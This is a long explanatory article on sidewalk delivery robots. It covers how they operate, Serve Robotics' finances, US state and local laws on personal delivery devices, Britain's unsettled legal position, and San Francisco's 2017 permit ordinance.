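# Sidewalk delivery robots and the governance of machines in public space

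## What is a sidewalk delivery robot, and who is involved in a delivery?

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries goods along sidewalks without a person riding or accompanying it. It mostly makes short trips to deliver restaurant meals and small grocery orders. The usual term in US state law is personal delivery device, or PDD. The robot steers itself for much of the way, and a remote operator can watch through its cameras and take over when the software cannot handle a situation.

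Sidewalk delivery robots were among the first autonomous machines that cities had to permit, limit or ban in spaces that everybody uses. The robots are small and slow, so their mistakes usually do little harm, and officials have had some room to try out rules. Disputes arose early about who is responsible for the robots and whether the people around them ever agreed to their presence.

Some of the vocabulary comes from those disputes. A pilot is a permitted deployment, limited in time, area or number of robots, that a company or city presents as a trial. A moratorium is a temporary halt while a government writes rules. Preemption occurs when a higher government, usually a state, passes a law that removes a lower government's power to make its own rules.

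### The machine

Starship Technologies, which two of Skype's founders started in 2014, builds one of the most common models. It has six wheels, stands about knee-high, weighs roughly 80 pounds (35 kilograms) empty and moves at about 4 miles an hour, the pace of a brisk walk. Most of the body is a cargo box with a locking lid, big enough for a few bags of shopping. The robot has cameras on all sides, and a flag on a thin pole makes it easier for drivers to see.

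Other models are bigger and faster. Serve Robotics, a Nasdaq-listed California company, runs a four-wheeled robot with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Serve says its current model has a top speed of 11 miles an hour, faster than most people run, though robots go far slower on crowded sidewalks.

In both machines, the software works out where the robot is, picks a path, detects obstacles and follows pedestrian signals. Two features of the street matter here, clear width and curb ramps. Clear width is the unobstructed width of sidewalk left for people to pass, which a robot reduces whether it is moving or stuck. A curb ramp is the short slope between sidewalk and roadway. Wheelchair users need curb ramps to cross, and most robots use the same ramps, although some can climb a low curb.

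### From order to handover

An order begins in a delivery app such as DoorDash, Grubhub or Uber Eats. The app takes the payment and assigns the job to a human courier or a robot, depending on the distance and whether a robot fleet covers the address. The robot normally belongs to a separate operating company, which runs the fleet and sends a machine to the restaurant from a depot or a waiting spot on a nearby sidewalk.

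At the restaurant, staff are responsible for noticing that the robot has arrived, carrying the food out and putting it in the box, which is extra work in a busy kitchen. In August 2026 Serve introduced Beacon, a countertop device that alerts staff when a robot is outside, according to Carscoops' *Grubhub And DoorDash Are Taking The Delivery Robots Uber Didn't Want*. Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026) added that Beacon lets restaurants deal with Serve directly. In that arrangement no third-party app is involved, and the operating company answers to the restaurant.

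Once the lid closes, the operating company is responsible for the trip. Its software does the ordinary driving. Its remote operators watch the robot through its cameras and help when the software can't handle something, such as a blocked path, a confusing junction or a wheel caught on broken paving. They can also drive the robot directly, which is called teleoperation. Companies track the intervention rate, which is how often a human has to help per hour, mile or delivery. How much human work this rate leaves out is disputed.

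Street crossings are the most dangerous part of the trip because the robot shares the roadway with cars. The operating company decides whether the robot may cross on its own or needs a remote operator's approval, and companies differ on this. A remote operator can help only while the connection holds. Serve Link, Serve's communication system, combines cellular, Wi-Fi and satellite networks to keep robots, off-board computers and human operators in contact, according to Scott (2026) in a *Foreign Policy Journal* article on Serve's partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia.

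The customer completes the delivery, because a robot cannot climb stairs or leave a bag at the door. The customer walks out to meet the robot, unlocks its lid with a phone and takes the food. The robot then drives to its next order, or to a depot to charge.

All of these parties have some agreement with at least one of the others. Bystanders have no such agreement, and they encounter the robot without having ordered from it or consented to its presence. On a busy street, they far outnumber customers. It may not be obvious to them whose robot it is, since advertisers can pay to wrap a Serve robot in their own design.

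### How the fleets grew

Starship began testing in the middle of the 2010s. Marble, a San Francisco start-up, put robots on that city's sidewalks in 2017, and the city's supervisors voted for tight limits the same year. Growth then shifted to more receptive places. In April 2018 Starship started delivering groceries in Milton Keynes, an English new town with a large network of paths away from the roads. In January 2019 George Mason University in Virginia became the first campus to include robot delivery in its meal plan, with 25 Starship machines. Campuses suit the robots because customers live close together, there are few cars, and a single institution can give permission.

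The pandemic raised demand for food delivery, especially by campus robots. Starship and Kiwibot, a smaller rival, sent hundreds of robots to universities and some city streets in the United States and Britain. By June 2023 Starship had 2,000 robots and had made more than five million deliveries. Amazon began testing a parcel robot called Scout near Seattle in 2019 and expanded to three more places, including Atlanta, but stopped the field tests in October 2022.

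The jump in American cities came later, mostly from Serve. The company started in 2017 as the robotics division of Postmates, a delivery app. Uber bought Postmates in 2020 and spun the robot business out in 2021, keeping a stake. Serve signed a commercial deal with Uber Eats in 2022, and in May 2023 the two companies expanded it to cover up to 2,000 robots, according to Mugglehead's *Serve Robotics didn't expect Uber to sell its entire stake*. Two years later, in the second quarter of 2025, Serve still had an average of only 160 robots making deliveries. On its earnings call that November, Serve Robotics (2025) told investors that it had deployed more than 1,000 robots, and in December it announced that it had built its 2,000th.

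The other large firms entered the business in different ways. Coco Robotics, which began in Los Angeles, first relied on remote drivers and later added autonomy. Like Serve, it takes orders from the big delivery apps. Avride grew out of the self-driving unit of Yandex, the Russian technology company, and works on driverless cars as well as delivery robots. By November 2026 it was active in 30 US markets and had passed one million deliveries. Starship is still strongest on campuses and in grocery delivery. Fleet sizes are hard to compare because a firm's total may include robots that are not on the street or not making deliveries.

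For the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) reported a deployed fleet of more than 2,000 robots but only 792 "daily active robots", meaning the average number performing deliveries. The 792 includes indoor machines from Diligent Robotics, a maker of hospital robots that Serve acquired in 2026, so somewhat less than 40% of the sidewalk robots were working on an average day.

### The business in 2026

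Serve has to publish its accounts, so it is the easiest operating company for outsiders to examine. In its third-quarter results, Serve Robotics (2025) projected that revenue would grow tenfold in 2026. Revenue for 2025 came to $2.7 million, so the projection implied roughly $26 million for 2026. That was still the analysts' consensus that S&P Global (2026) published at the start of July.

Five weeks later, on 6 August, Serve cut its guidance to between $9 million and $10 million, citing lower than expected delivery volume through Uber Eats. On that day's earnings call, Serve Robotics (2026) said that volume through Uber had fallen for the first time after growing for 17 quarters in a row. Ali Kashani, the chief executive, attributed the fall to changes in how the two companies worked together and said that demand from customers and merchants had held steady. He did not expect to renew the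 Uber agreement when it expires in early 2027 unless the arrangement improved. He also said that Uber had supplied only a limited share of the quarter's revenue. The cut removed growth that Serve had expected, but very little existing income.

That is Serve's account. Uber disclosed the next day that it had sold its entire stake in the company, according to Axios, and Mugglehead reported that Uber had been moving money towards robotaxis.

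Serve had replacements to announce within two weeks. Grubhub began offering its robots at more than 100 merchants in Chicago and almost 200 in Los Angeles, as well as in Alexandria, Virginia. DoorDash, whose business with Serve had grown by nearly half in a single quarter, added San Jose and Washington, D.C. Serve also began using "micro depots", existing parking facilities where it can charge, repair and dispatch robots without building a hub. (Carscoops placed the first of these in Miami, while Axios connected the idea with Washington.)

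Serve's results since then have been mixed. Revenue fell from $3.2 million in the second quarter to $2.83 million in July to September, Sanders (2026) reported in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*. Serve has still raised its outlook for the year to $12 million, Scott noted in December, against $150 million in adjusted operating expenses. It had taken in about $9 million by the end of September, so the new outlook implies only about $3 million for the last quarter, roughly the same as in each of the three before it.

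Investors' money is keeping the fleet on the street for now. In the first half of 2026, Serve's operations used $84.7 million in cash, and the company raised almost exactly that amount by selling new shares. It ended June with $240 million in cash and securities, enough for a little under a year and a half at the same rate.

### The industry's case

One argument for the robots is that a car weighing well over a ton is a poor way to move a burrito ten blocks. If a small electric machine makes the trip instead, there should be one car fewer on the street, with less noise and exhaust. The other argument is that a robot that needs human help only now and then should eventually be cheaper than a courier, whose time is the main cost of a short delivery.

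The cost claim is the one that has been measured to some extent, and so far the measurements go against it. In the second quarter of 2026, Serve spent $12.0 million on the direct cost of providing its services and earned $3.2 million in revenue. Research and administration cost extra, and the net loss was $64.1 million. The ratio of direct costs to revenue is improving, from about $5.50 for each dollar of revenue a year earlier to about $3.70 now. More than half of Serve's robots are idle, so it could also spread its costs over more orders. But Serve credited the latest improvement in its margin to more recurring revenue, which has higher margins, and that doesn't show that the deliveries themselves are getting cheaper.

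Advertising made up nearly half of Serve's food delivery revenue in that quarter. Even if all $3.2 million had come from food delivery, which it did not, the fees for carrying food could not have been much more than $1.6 million, or less than ten dollars a day for each deployed robot. A good part of what Serve sells, then, is the attention of people on the sidewalk, most of whom are bystanders. In August the company went further with Characters, robots that talk with passers-by in the persona of a brand. The first, for Grubhub, is a hamburger called Chomp.

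The environmental claim is plausible but much harder to check. A small electric robot surely uses less energy than a car over the same few blocks. It replaces a car trip only if the courier would have driven, though, and in the dense neighborhoods where the robots work best, plenty of couriers already ride bicycles or scooters. The staff who rescue and service the robots also have to travel. To check the claim, an outsider would need the number of deliveries, the kind of vehicle each one replaced, and the miles that support crews drove. Serve's second-quarter results include none of these.

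## Who decides whether robots may use a sidewalk?

Whoever controls the sidewalk could require an operating company to provide those figures as a condition of access. In the United States, that power starts with the states, which leave most of the daily control to cities. Cities license café tables, approve construction and fine people who block the way. A state legislature can preempt any part of that control, and many have done so for sidewalk delivery robots. Around the start of 2021, more than 20 states allowed personal delivery devices, according to *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways*, a notice to residents from Yeadon Borough, a small town next to Philadelphia.

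The same robot can therefore be lawful on one side of a border and unlawful on the other. Serve's current robot has a top speed of 11 miles an hour, which is within Pennsylvania's limit of 12 for a Philadelphia sidewalk but over the limit of 10 in Alexandria, Virginia, where Serve runs robots. In California, whether a robot is lawful can depend on the city, and in Britain it is unclear whether the robots are lawful at all.

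### Inside a state PDD law

Virginia had already approved delivery robots by May 2017, when a San Francisco supervisor proposed a ban (Darrow, 2017, *High-Tech Haven San Francisco May Kick Delivery Robots to the Curb*).

Legislators had to get past an old rule that vehicles generally may not drive on sidewalks, since a motorized box on wheels looks a lot like a vehicle. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) excluded the robots from the legal definition of "vehicle" and gave them the rights and duties of a pedestrian on sidewalks and crosswalks.

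The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), which became Act 106 without the governor's signature, changed the definition of a pedestrian in state traffic law. The Act replaced "a natural person afoot" with a definition that covers an individual on foot, a disabled person using a wheelchair or similar device, and a personal delivery device (PDD).

In practice the label mostly governs how robots and drivers must treat each other. A robot has to obey pedestrian signals, and a driver owes it roughly what the driver would owe a person in the same crosswalk. But both states require robots to yield to people on foot. Virginia has loosened this duty a little. Its 2017 text required a robot to yield to any pedestrian, while the current text requires it to yield to "or otherwise not unreasonably interfere with" pedestrians.

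The main limits in the two states are as follows.

| | Virginia, 2017 | Virginia, current | Pennsylvania, Act 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without cargo | under 50 lb | up to 500 lb | up to 550 lb |
| Speed on sidewalks | 10 mph | 10 mph | 12 mph |
| Use of the roadway | only to cross | roadside, if no sidewalk is available and the speed limit is 25 mph or less | shoulder or roadway, normally where the speed limit is 25 mph or less |
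| Human oversight | a person must control or monitor the robot | no such clause | a person close by at first, then a remote monitor |
| Liability insurance | no requirement | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| State permit | no | no | yes, renewed every year |

The weight limit changed most. Virginia raised it tenfold in 2020, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill summary, *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). Today's Starship robot, at roughly 80 pounds, would have been too heavy for the original law. Kinetic energy rises in proportion to weight and to the square of speed, so the heaviest robot that Pennsylvania allows, at full sidewalk speed, carries about 16 times the energy of the heaviest one that Virginia allowed in 2017. The new limits allow robots much heavier than those that now carry restaurant meals.

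Pennsylvania also caps the width at 32 inches. On a five-foot sidewalk, a robot that wide leaves 28 inches of clear width.

The $100,000 of insurance that Virginia requires covers the combined operations of all the robots under one operator's control, according to the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, so a fleet of 500 needs no more cover than a single machine. Both states also exclude the customer from their definition of an operator. Virginia's 2017 definition also excluded any firm that "only arranges for and dispatches" a robot, which seems to describe a delivery app.

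Virginia and Pennsylvania have diverged on human oversight. Virginia dropped the monitoring clause from its PDD section in 2020. In Pennsylvania's Phase 1, an employee must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. This phase lasts 90 to 180 days, though a company that can certify a safe record may skip it. In Phase 2, a remote operator monitors the robot. The operator must have a US driver's license and be able to override the robot. Neither state limits how many robots one person may watch at a time, though someone watching 20 is presumably much less effective than someone watching two.

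Only Pennsylvania makes companies apply before they start. An applicant has to tell the state's transportation department, PennDOT, which towns and routes it plans to use, how it will train its remote operators, and how a police officer can stop a robot. If PennDOT doesn't respond within 30 days, the company automatically gets its permit.

The legislature limited PennDOT's authority in other ways too. The department cannot keep a company in Phase 1 beyond 180 days unless the company agrees, and it cannot add licensing requirements for remote operators. It can revoke a permit only after offering a hearing and finding either a willful violation that led to death, serious injury or property damage, or a demonstrated inability to operate safely. By October 2025, PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* listed four authorized companies across three cities. Two of them, Tiny Mile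 and Avride, were in Philadelphia, and both had reached Phase 2.

### What the state leaves to the city

Almost all of these laws include a clause on local powers. Small differences in wording determine whether a city can refuse robots or can only ask operators to keep them away from a particular corner.

North Carolina leaves its cities the most authority over delivery robots. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Local regulation* (2020) lets a local government ban personal delivery devices throughout its territory if it determines that a ban is necessary for the safety of people on streets and sidewalks. The clause does not require the local government to consult the company that operates them.

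Arizona cities may not make rules that are inconsistent with state law. However, the Arizona Legislature's *Local authority regulations; peace officers* lets them ban robots from a specified zone, either entirely or at certain hours, such as from the busiest blocks at lunchtime, to protect public health and safety.

Iowa limits how cities can regulate delivery robots. The Iowa Legislature's *Regulation by local authorities* allows a city to close certain roads and pedestrian areas to robots if their operation there would be a safety hazard. It also bars cities from taking several other measures, including charging extra fees, requiring licenses and restricting hours of operation.

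Virginia's rule on banning robots from sidewalks is in a section of the state code titled *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*. Cities may ban robots from designated sidewalks, just as they may ban skateboards, if they put up signs. They don't have to show a hazard. They may not regulate the robots' design, licensing, taxation or insurance, or what the robots carry. A robot may use the side of a slow road if no sidewalk is available, and a city may add safety requirements for that but may not forbid it. If a closed sidewalk counts as unavailable, a town that closes one to robots might just move them into the street.

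Pennsylvania's clause is among the most restrictive for municipalities. A municipality may ban robots from a road or pedestrian area only where it "determines that the operation of the personal delivery device would constitute a hazard", and only after consulting the company. It may also allow robots on somewhat faster roads, but otherwise it "may not regulate the operation" of robots on its streets and sidewalks.

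For Philadelphia, this means that the city council cannot cap the number of robots, set a curfew or run its own permit scheme. The text does not expressly stop the council from declaring every sidewalk in the city a hazard. But the council would have to consult the companies first and then defend the finding, and the wording reads more naturally as a power over particular places. Warnes (2026), in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, wrote that technology companies had persuaded the authorities in Philadelphia to classify robots as pedestrians, but the state legislature made that classification, for all of Pennsylvania, in 2020. Philadelphians who object would have to complain to the legislature in Harrisburg.

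California has left its cities room to regulate sidewalk robots themselves. Its constitution lets a city make any local rule that does not conflict with state law, so rules there have varied more than they could have among Pennsylvania's cities. Kovacic, Marvin and While (2024), in *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology*, found that California's municipal authorities had tried prohibitive, permissive and collaborative approaches. San Francisco adopted a strict ordinance, while arrangements elsewhere in the state have been friendlier to the robots.

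### Britain, where nobody has decided

In Britain, Parliament and national ministers have the power to decide but have not yet used it. Hendy (2026), answering for the Department for Transport in April, confirmed in *Delivery Services* that no specific legislation on delivery robots exists. Older laws apply instead, but they are poorly suited to the robots.

In a letter to a fellow member of Parliament, Browne (2024), then a transport minister, considered how British law applies to delivery robots. In that law, a "road" includes the pavement, the British word for a sidewalk, and the Highways Act 1835 forbids people to drive "carriages" on the footpath. Browne saw no reason why a delivery robot should not count as a mechanically propelled vehicle designed for road use, in which case it would have to meet the legal requirements for motor vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Bill, which Parliament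 was then debating, would not have removed this obstacle, because it allowed a self-driving vehicle to be authorized only if it was already lawful as a motor vehicle. On this reading, the robot is a vehicle and may not use the pavement.

The reading may be wrong. Hendy (2025) repeated most of it in a letter of February 2025, but said only that robots were "likely" to be mechanically propelled vehicles and added that no court had tested the point. Starship says that its robots are certainly not carriages and that Parliament in the 1830s did not have grocery robots in mind. The second claim is true but does not settle much, because courts often apply old words to new machines.

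In October 2026 the pedestrian charity Living Streets named seven towns and cities where delivery robots were running, including Leeds, Bristol and Cambridge, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The delivery app Deliveroo was about to introduce robots from Coco in Canary Wharf, London.

In May, Lightwood (2026), a junior transport minister, told Parliament in *Delivery Services* that the government had not approved any pavement robot operations and had no involvement in them. On 7 July, Lightwood added that existing robots operate "in partnership with the relevant local authority", as Business Matters reported. A few weeks earlier, Living Streets (2026) had told the transport secretary of at least one case in which a company had not notified the council beforehand. A council's agreement makes a complaint from the council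 less likely, but it does not change whether the robots are legal, because a council cannot set aside an Act of Parliament.

The government now plans to give delivery robots a legal route through its Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would create "sandboxes", which the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes as supervised, time-limited trials in which ministers can switch off or change a law that stands in the way. The government would first identify the legal obstacles, presumably including the 1835 ban on carriages, and then legislate for a sandbox. Companies would apply and agree on the scope and safeguards. Officials could pause a trial if risks emerged, and ministers could ask Parliament to make the change permanent if the evidence was good. In September HM Treasury, in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), gave delivery robots as a possible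 use and promised that the powers would be ready next year.

In the answer of 7 July, Lightwood left local leaders to decide whether to hold a trial and how to shape it. In a second answer on 15 July, *Delivery Services* (2026), the Department for Transport promised that no permanent regulations would come into force "without detailed public consultation". It also said that a key part of the trial would be understanding the effects on pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable.

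That promise covers permanent rules, so people who live where a trial takes place have no similar guarantee. In a September announcement, the Treasury told ministers that public consultations "are not always required" and encouraged departments to find other ways to gather views. The announcement did not withdraw the July promise, but the two are in tension, so anyone relying on the promise should probably want to see it in the bill.

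Warnes used government emails obtained under freedom of information law to trace the plan to years of lobbying by Starship, whose head of global public affairs had back-to-back meetings with senior officials. The emails are good evidence that Starship had access to officials, but weaker evidence that its lobbying caused the bill, because the sandbox powers would also cover medicines, shipping and AI, and the government wanted them for its general growth policy.

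If ministers keep to what they have said, English council leaders could refuse a trial outright, which would give them more power than Philadelphia has. A separate measure, the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, would also let local leaders decide where such delivery vehicles may go, according to Lightwood (2026). National permission and local control can evidently coexist, so states that permit the robots but leave very little local control have chosen to do so.

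### One rulebook or many

Operating companies want uniform rules mainly to reduce costs and legal uncertainty. Starship complains that legal doubt in Britain holds back investment, and points out that countries with friendlier laws have overtaken Britain as a market. The complaint has some merit. Avride works in 30 US markets, and under purely local rules it might face 30 different weight limits, insurance requirements and marking standards. A robot on a two-mile trip could cross a city line and need a different label. Small towns also benefit somewhat from a state standard, since a borough with a handful of employees lacks the staff to test brakes.

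The Pennsylvania Municipal League (2020) argued for local control in a letter to the state House Transportation Committee while Act 106 was still a bill. The League said that only a municipality knows whether its streets and sidewalks are ready for the robots, and that the municipality will have to answer to residents when something goes wrong. It also asked who would tell the company that a sidewalk is closed for repairs, and what would happen when a robot meets a person in a wheelchair and there is no room to pass. The League questioned how a town would use its power to ban robots from hazardous places, and whether the town would have to guess in advance where they might go.

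Legislators kept the parts of the bill that the League disliked most, including preemption, the 550-pound limit, the $100,000 insurance minimum and automatic approval after 30 days. They added a requirement that the company give a municipality 30 days' notice before it starts operating there. This gives towns some warning, but the notice need not list the routes. Those are in the company's application to PennDOT, which a town can request as a public record.

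Much of this disagreement looks avoidable, because the companies mostly complain about rules for the robots themselves, while the League mostly asks about the places where they operate. Rules on brakes, lights, markings and insurance can be the same everywhere with little disadvantage to anyone. Sidewalk widths and after-school crowds vary from block to block, and city employees are the ones who know about them. Virginia comes fairly close to dividing power along these lines.

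Fleet size is a harder question because a cap restricts a company's business but may also be the most useful rule available to a city. Fifty robots affect a shopping district differently than five do, even if every one meets the state's standards. Pennsylvania and Iowa sided with the companies by barring local limits on operations, and neither state set a cap of its own.

A state regulator should have an advantage over a city because it can see every company's record in every town. Pennsylvania requires a company renewing its permit to report how many trips each robot made in the past year and to list its accidents involving injury or property damage. But the legislature exempted most of what companies submit, including the trip counts but not the accident lists, from the state's public records law. A resident of Philadelphia can therefore request the number of accidents a company reported,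 but has no right to the trip count needed to calculate an accident rate.

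## What did San Francisco restrict, and what followed?

San Francisco requires much more information from companies than Pennsylvania does. Companies testing delivery robots on the city's sidewalks must send officials their data every month, including records of collisions, malfunctions and complaints. The law has no clause like Pennsylvania's that keeps trip counts out of public records. But it allows only nine robots citywide, at walking pace on industrial streets, which limits how much there is to report.

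This law is a permit scheme that allows testing of delivery robots but prohibits commercial service. Norman Yee, a city supervisor, proposed a ban in May 2017, but he and the other sponsors had turned it into a permit scheme by the time the Board of Supervisors voted that December. News outlets often call the law a ban, probably because it prohibits commercial service. ABC7 News' *Postmates gets permit to test robot delivery on SF sidewalks* (2019) described the robots as banned since 2018, and The Spoon, a food technology site, also wrote of San Francisco's robot ban.

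### From a ban to a permit

Marble, the local start-up, was already making test deliveries before the city had set rules. KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor, Tech Company Battle Over Food Delivery Robots* described its machine as looking like a large cooler on top of an electric wheelchair frame. Yee's first worry, Darrow reported, was that such machines would get in the way of elderly people, children and people with disabilities. He also asked how the city would enforce limits on where the robots went and how fast, and he expected them to eliminate jobs.

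Yee also wanted to act early, while the city could still refuse the robots. Uber and Lyft drivers had filled the streets before anyone wrote rules for them, and by the time the city and the state tried, customers were attached to the service. By that stage, he told KQED, an industry seems to have plenty of spare money for lobbying. He saw no reason for San Franciscans to be the "guinea pigs" when companies could make their robots safe somewhere else.

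The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) shows the original ban crossed out next to the text that replaced it. The ban covered every public sidewalk and right of way. It made each robot trip a separate misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in the county jail, or both. Since it applied to any person who operated a robot, an employee could in principle have gone to jail for doing the company's work.

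Matt Delaney, Marble's chief executive, called a ban reactionary and denied that his company, which was already operating on the sidewalks, wanted to grow too big to regulate. Marble, Starship and Postmates asked the city to regulate the robots rather than forbid them, according to SFBay's *SF moves toward shunning robots from sidewalks*. The Chamber of Commerce also opposed the ban.

A committee nonetheless recommended the ban on 11 October. Six days later Yee brought the full Board a rewritten bill that allowed limited testing, and the Board voted 11 to 0 to send it back to committee. Both Marble and a regional council of the Teamsters, the union that represents many delivery drivers, supported the rewrite, according to KTVU's *SF's Proposed ban on delivery robots dropped in favor of permit program*. Cathy DeLuca of the pedestrian group Walk SF called it "not a perfect solution" but expected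 the strongest rules on sidewalk robots in the country.

That day, Supervisor Mark Farrell warned that if the city ignored the issue, the technology industry would innovate around it. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, a co-sponsor of the bill, thought that most San Franciscans did not want robots on their sidewalks at all, and that voters might put the question on the ballot if the Board did too little.

The bill still included jail terms after it changed from a ban to a permit system, and lost them only in later drafting. Supervisors amended the bill at three more meetings, deleting some of its provisions.

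| | Permit wording that supervisors struck out | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Robots per company | 2 | 3 |
| Limit for the whole city | 3 active permits | 9 robots |
| Top speed | 2 mph | 3 mph |
| Sidewalk space | the least crowded grade of sidewalk, at the width city policy recommends | room for the robot and for disabled people's paths, or 6 feet of effective width |
| Test data | on request | every month |
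| Criminal penalty | up to $1,000 and six months in jail, for each trip | fines of $100 to $500, none for employees |
| Review after the first year | a Board hearing, with a report from Public Works | the report only |

The changes gave companies slightly more room to test and increased their reporting requirements. The Board also dropped its obligation to hold a hearing on how the scheme was working.

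The bill passed its final vote on 12 December by 10 votes to 0, with Farrell in favor, and took effect on 21 January 2018 as section 794 of the Public Works Code. Yee called it the "first and most restrictive" law of its kind, according to SupplyChainBrain. He had first concluded that the robots were impossible to regulate, but seven months later he had sponsored thirteen operating requirements for them, so his critics seem to have been right at least that regulation was possible.

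### What counts as an autonomous delivery device

The San Francisco Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* defines a device as autonomous if it moves goods "without a human operator sitting or standing upon and actively and physically controlling" it. A robot that a remote operator steers for the entire trip therefore counts as autonomous, so the machines that Coco first ran with remote drivers would have counted too.

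This suits the law's purpose well enough, because pedestrians encounter the same machine whether software or a person is steering it, and a company can't escape the rules by hiring remote drivers. But the definition doesn't specify how much of the driving the software must do, so San Francisco's "autonomous" devices are not necessarily self-driving. Read literally, it might even cover a motorized hand truck with a courier walking behind it, though that was presumably unintended.

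Unlike the original ban, the final definition covers only commercial use, so a resident's homemade robot would fall outside it. The law also does not govern robots on streets that the city's transportation agency controls. A delivery robot that kept to the roadway would need different permissions.

### What the rules were for

Several rules keep the robots away from crowds. Companies may test only in zones for "production, design and repair", such as areas of workshops, warehouses and light industry. They must also avoid "high-injury corridors", streets the city's road safety program has identified as dangerous. The sidewalk must either have six feet of effective width or leave room for disabled people's paths of travel during the test. A 32-inch-wide robot, the widest Pennsylvania allows, would leave 40 inches of a six-foot sidewalk, before accounting for the person walking with it.

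The speed limit of 3 miles an hour is about an ordinary walking pace, so a robot will rarely catch up with a pedestrian. Starship's robots normally travel faster than that. Robots must also yield to pedestrians and cyclists, obey signals, carry headlights and make a warning noise that people nearby can hear.

A human operator has to stay within 30 feet of the robot for the whole test. KTVU reported that this requirement, like the self-driving car permits of the time, was meant to ensure that someone nearby could take control quickly.

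The limits on time and number of robots keep each test small and require the company to return to the city for permission to continue. A permit lasts 180 days, and the director of Public Works, the department that looks after the sidewalks, may extend it twice by 90 days each, for a maximum of 360 days. To get an extension, the company must hand over all its data so far and describe any safety incidents. Each permit covers three robots and the city allows nine in total, so no single company can use up the allowance, although a company may apply for a second permit if few others have applied.

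For each application, the company must post notices along the route for 20 days, and Public Works must take comments and hold a public hearing. Anyone unhappy with the director's decision can appeal to the Board of Supervisors. The appeal originally cost $300. By June 2025 the San Francisco Public Works Code had added another $225, though the Board's clerk may waive the appeal fee for neighborhood groups.

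The company may not operate any robot during an appeal, and the Board has up to 90 days from the filing deadline to decide. A single opponent could therefore pay $525 and delay a six-month test by about three months, and the law does not pause the permit's term in the meantime. But the Board's decision is final, so a company that wins does not face a second appeal there.

Each robot must also carry a unique identifier with contact details, so that people can find the company responsible. The company must keep the robot on private property when it isn't being tested, so it can't wait for orders on the sidewalk. The company must cover any claims against the city that arise from the tests. San Francisco Public Works' *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) requires at least $1 million in insurance per occurrence, ten times what Virginia and Pennsylvania require.

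The monthly reports must include the data each robot collects, such as location records and photographs. Companies must also report the participating restaurants or shops and every incident, including public complaints and tampering. To account for their robots, companies must therefore give the city pictures of passers-by, although applicants must explain in a privacy policy how they will use and protect these images. Applicants must also describe how they have considered potential labor disputes, which is roughly the closest the paperwork comes to addressing Yee's concern about jobs.

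The criminal fines are small, at up to $100 for a first violation, $200 for a second and $500 for any further violation within a year. The city cannot impose them on employees, so the person walking beside the robot doesn't pay for the company's decision. As worded, though, they apply only to a "permittee", so a company that never sought a permit would face only the civil penalty of up to $500 a day and the administrative penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. Neither would matter much to a company the size of Serve. Losing its permit probably would, because a company cannot get another one if the director revokes its permit for breaking the conditions.

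### Why the 30-foot rule removes the labor saving

The companies' cost argument assumes that a robot needs human help only occasionally, but the 30-foot rule requires someone to walk with it for the whole trip.

For a customer one mile from the restaurant, a robot traveling at 3 miles an hour takes 40 minutes to make the round trip, and its attendant spends that time on one meal. A bicycle courier traveling at 10 miles an hour takes 12 minutes. If both workers earn $20 an hour, the courier's time costs $4 and the attendant's costs more than $13, and the company also has to pay for the robot.

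Serve's Ali Kashani said that a human delivery costs about $10 on average and that the goal was to reach about $1, according to ABC7 News' *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off* (2026). At $20 an hour, $1 pays for three minutes of a person's time and leaves nothing to cover the robot. One attendant could perhaps walk with three robots, but only if the three customers lived close together, and in that case a cyclist could carry the three bags instead.

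None of this makes the rule a bad one for an early test, which doesn't need to turn a profit. But San Francisco requires the attendant for as long as the permit lasts, whereas Pennsylvania's similar rule covers only a first phase. San Francisco's law has no next stage, so a company could run its robots for a year without an incident and be no closer to having a legal delivery service.

Companies can carry real goods for businesses during a test, and they list on the permit form everything the robots will transport. A test is therefore closer to a small commercial service than it looks, but the attendant makes such a service uneconomic.

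### The Postmates permit

The first approval made the news more than a year and a half later, in August 2019. Public Works had conditionally approved Postmates, where Serve began, but had not yet issued the permit, according to Automotive Fleet's *San Francisco Grants Postmates Delivery Robot Permission to Test on Sidewalks* (2019). The permit would cover three robots for 180 days. The Spoon reported that month that Postmates already had the city's "first-ever permit" for sidewalk robots.

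The robot was about the size of a cooler and could carry 50 pounds. A human "pilot" monitored it remotely, but this does not satisfy the 30-foot rule, so Postmates would also have needed somebody on foot. It is unclear what the results of the test were.

It is also unclear whether Public Works ever wrote the report the law requires. The department had to give the Board a summary of the companies' data, with findings and recommendations, within a year of issuing the first permit. If it issued the Postmates permit soon after the conditional approval, the report was due in the second half of 2020. If the Board had kept its duty to hold a hearing, a missing report would have been hard to overlook.

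The reporting duty may not have lasted. In July 2026 the Board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that removes or reduces many of the reports required of city departments, Mission Local (2026) reported. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundancies in the city code, and the Board's clerk and others objected that supervisors could not make sense of all the changes. The ordinance's title, as given in June in SF Quorum's *Ordinance #250630*, lists more than a hundred subjects. It doesn't name delivery robots, but it includes "various obsolete reporting requirements", which could easily cover a report on a program with at most nine robots.

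Yee's wider project did have a lasting effect. On the day he gave up the ban, he introduced a resolution calling for a general framework for new technologies. In a 2019 ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors complained of launches in the city "without sufficient time for public review or input" and cited its 2018 resolution, which had raised the idea of an Office of Emerging Technology. The Board took the same position in December 2025, when it voted unanimously to require prior approval in a dispute over DoorDash's plans to test delivery drones in the Mission District (Maripuu, 2025, *San Francisco supervisors restrict DoorDash from delivery drone testing within city limits*).

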